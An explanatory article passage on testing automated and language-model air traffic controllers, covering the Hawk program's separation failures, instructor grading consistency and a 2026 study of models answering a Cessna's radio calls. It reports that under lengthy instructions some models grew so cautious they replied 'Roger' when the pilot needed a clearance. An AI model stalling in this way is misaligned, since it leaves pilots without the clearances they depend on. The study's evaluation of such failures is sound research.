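A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area, so neither program passed. According to the assessor's comments, both kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. They failed on safety because the course also requires a controller to *ensure* separation, which means issuing clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if nobody gave another instruction. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths, one climbing through the other's altitude. A program might correctly calculate that the climbing aircraft will be clear in time,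 but a trainee learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the paths have crossed, because the pilot may respond late or the wind may change. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

That stricter standard is especially important for uncrewed aircraft. If the control link fails or another call blocks the next instruction, the aircraft will keep following its last clearance, and a program that relied on a timely correction would leave it in danger.

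Hawk improved substantially in seven months because its rules were revised in response to the instructors' reports. But the test is only the first stage of a controller's training, and it leaves out radio communication, since the programs sent their instructions directly to the simulator. The instructors' grades also differed considerably. When at least seven of them graded the same 19 runs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were about as consistent in grading the programs as in grading human trainees.

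In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) found that language models were better at radio phrasing than at giving the correct instruction. They transcribed the radio calls of a Cessna on a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay and gave the pilot's 36 calls one by one to nine models, each of which had to reply as the controller. Another model graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for using the call sign properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. A human expert who regraded 180 replies gave scores about a point higher and also found correctness the weakest area. The expert could see the first grades, so the two sets of grades are not fully independent.

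More detailed instructions did not help. The longest set of rules made the models so cautious that some answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance. Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. A remote pilot who heard this would know it was not a clearance and would wait or go around. A fluent clearance for the wrong altitude would be much more dangerous because nothing in its wording would make the pilot suspicious.

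The low score for correctness is weak evidence about what language models could do as controllers. The models had no radar picture, no list of traffic and no map of the airspace, so they often could not have known the right instruction. Real controllers would also do badly without that information. The researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and connecting future ones to live traffic data. A more promising design might leave the decisions to a program like Hawk and use a language model only to phrase them and understand the replies, but neither team tested that combination.

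Software on both ends would also weaken the checks that people now make on each other. Suppose the ground program and the aircraft use the same terrain database, and a ridge is missing from it. The program clears the aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet, and the aircraft checks the clearance, finds nothing wrong and reads it back correctly. A remote pilot whose separate chart shows the ridge could still answer "unable".
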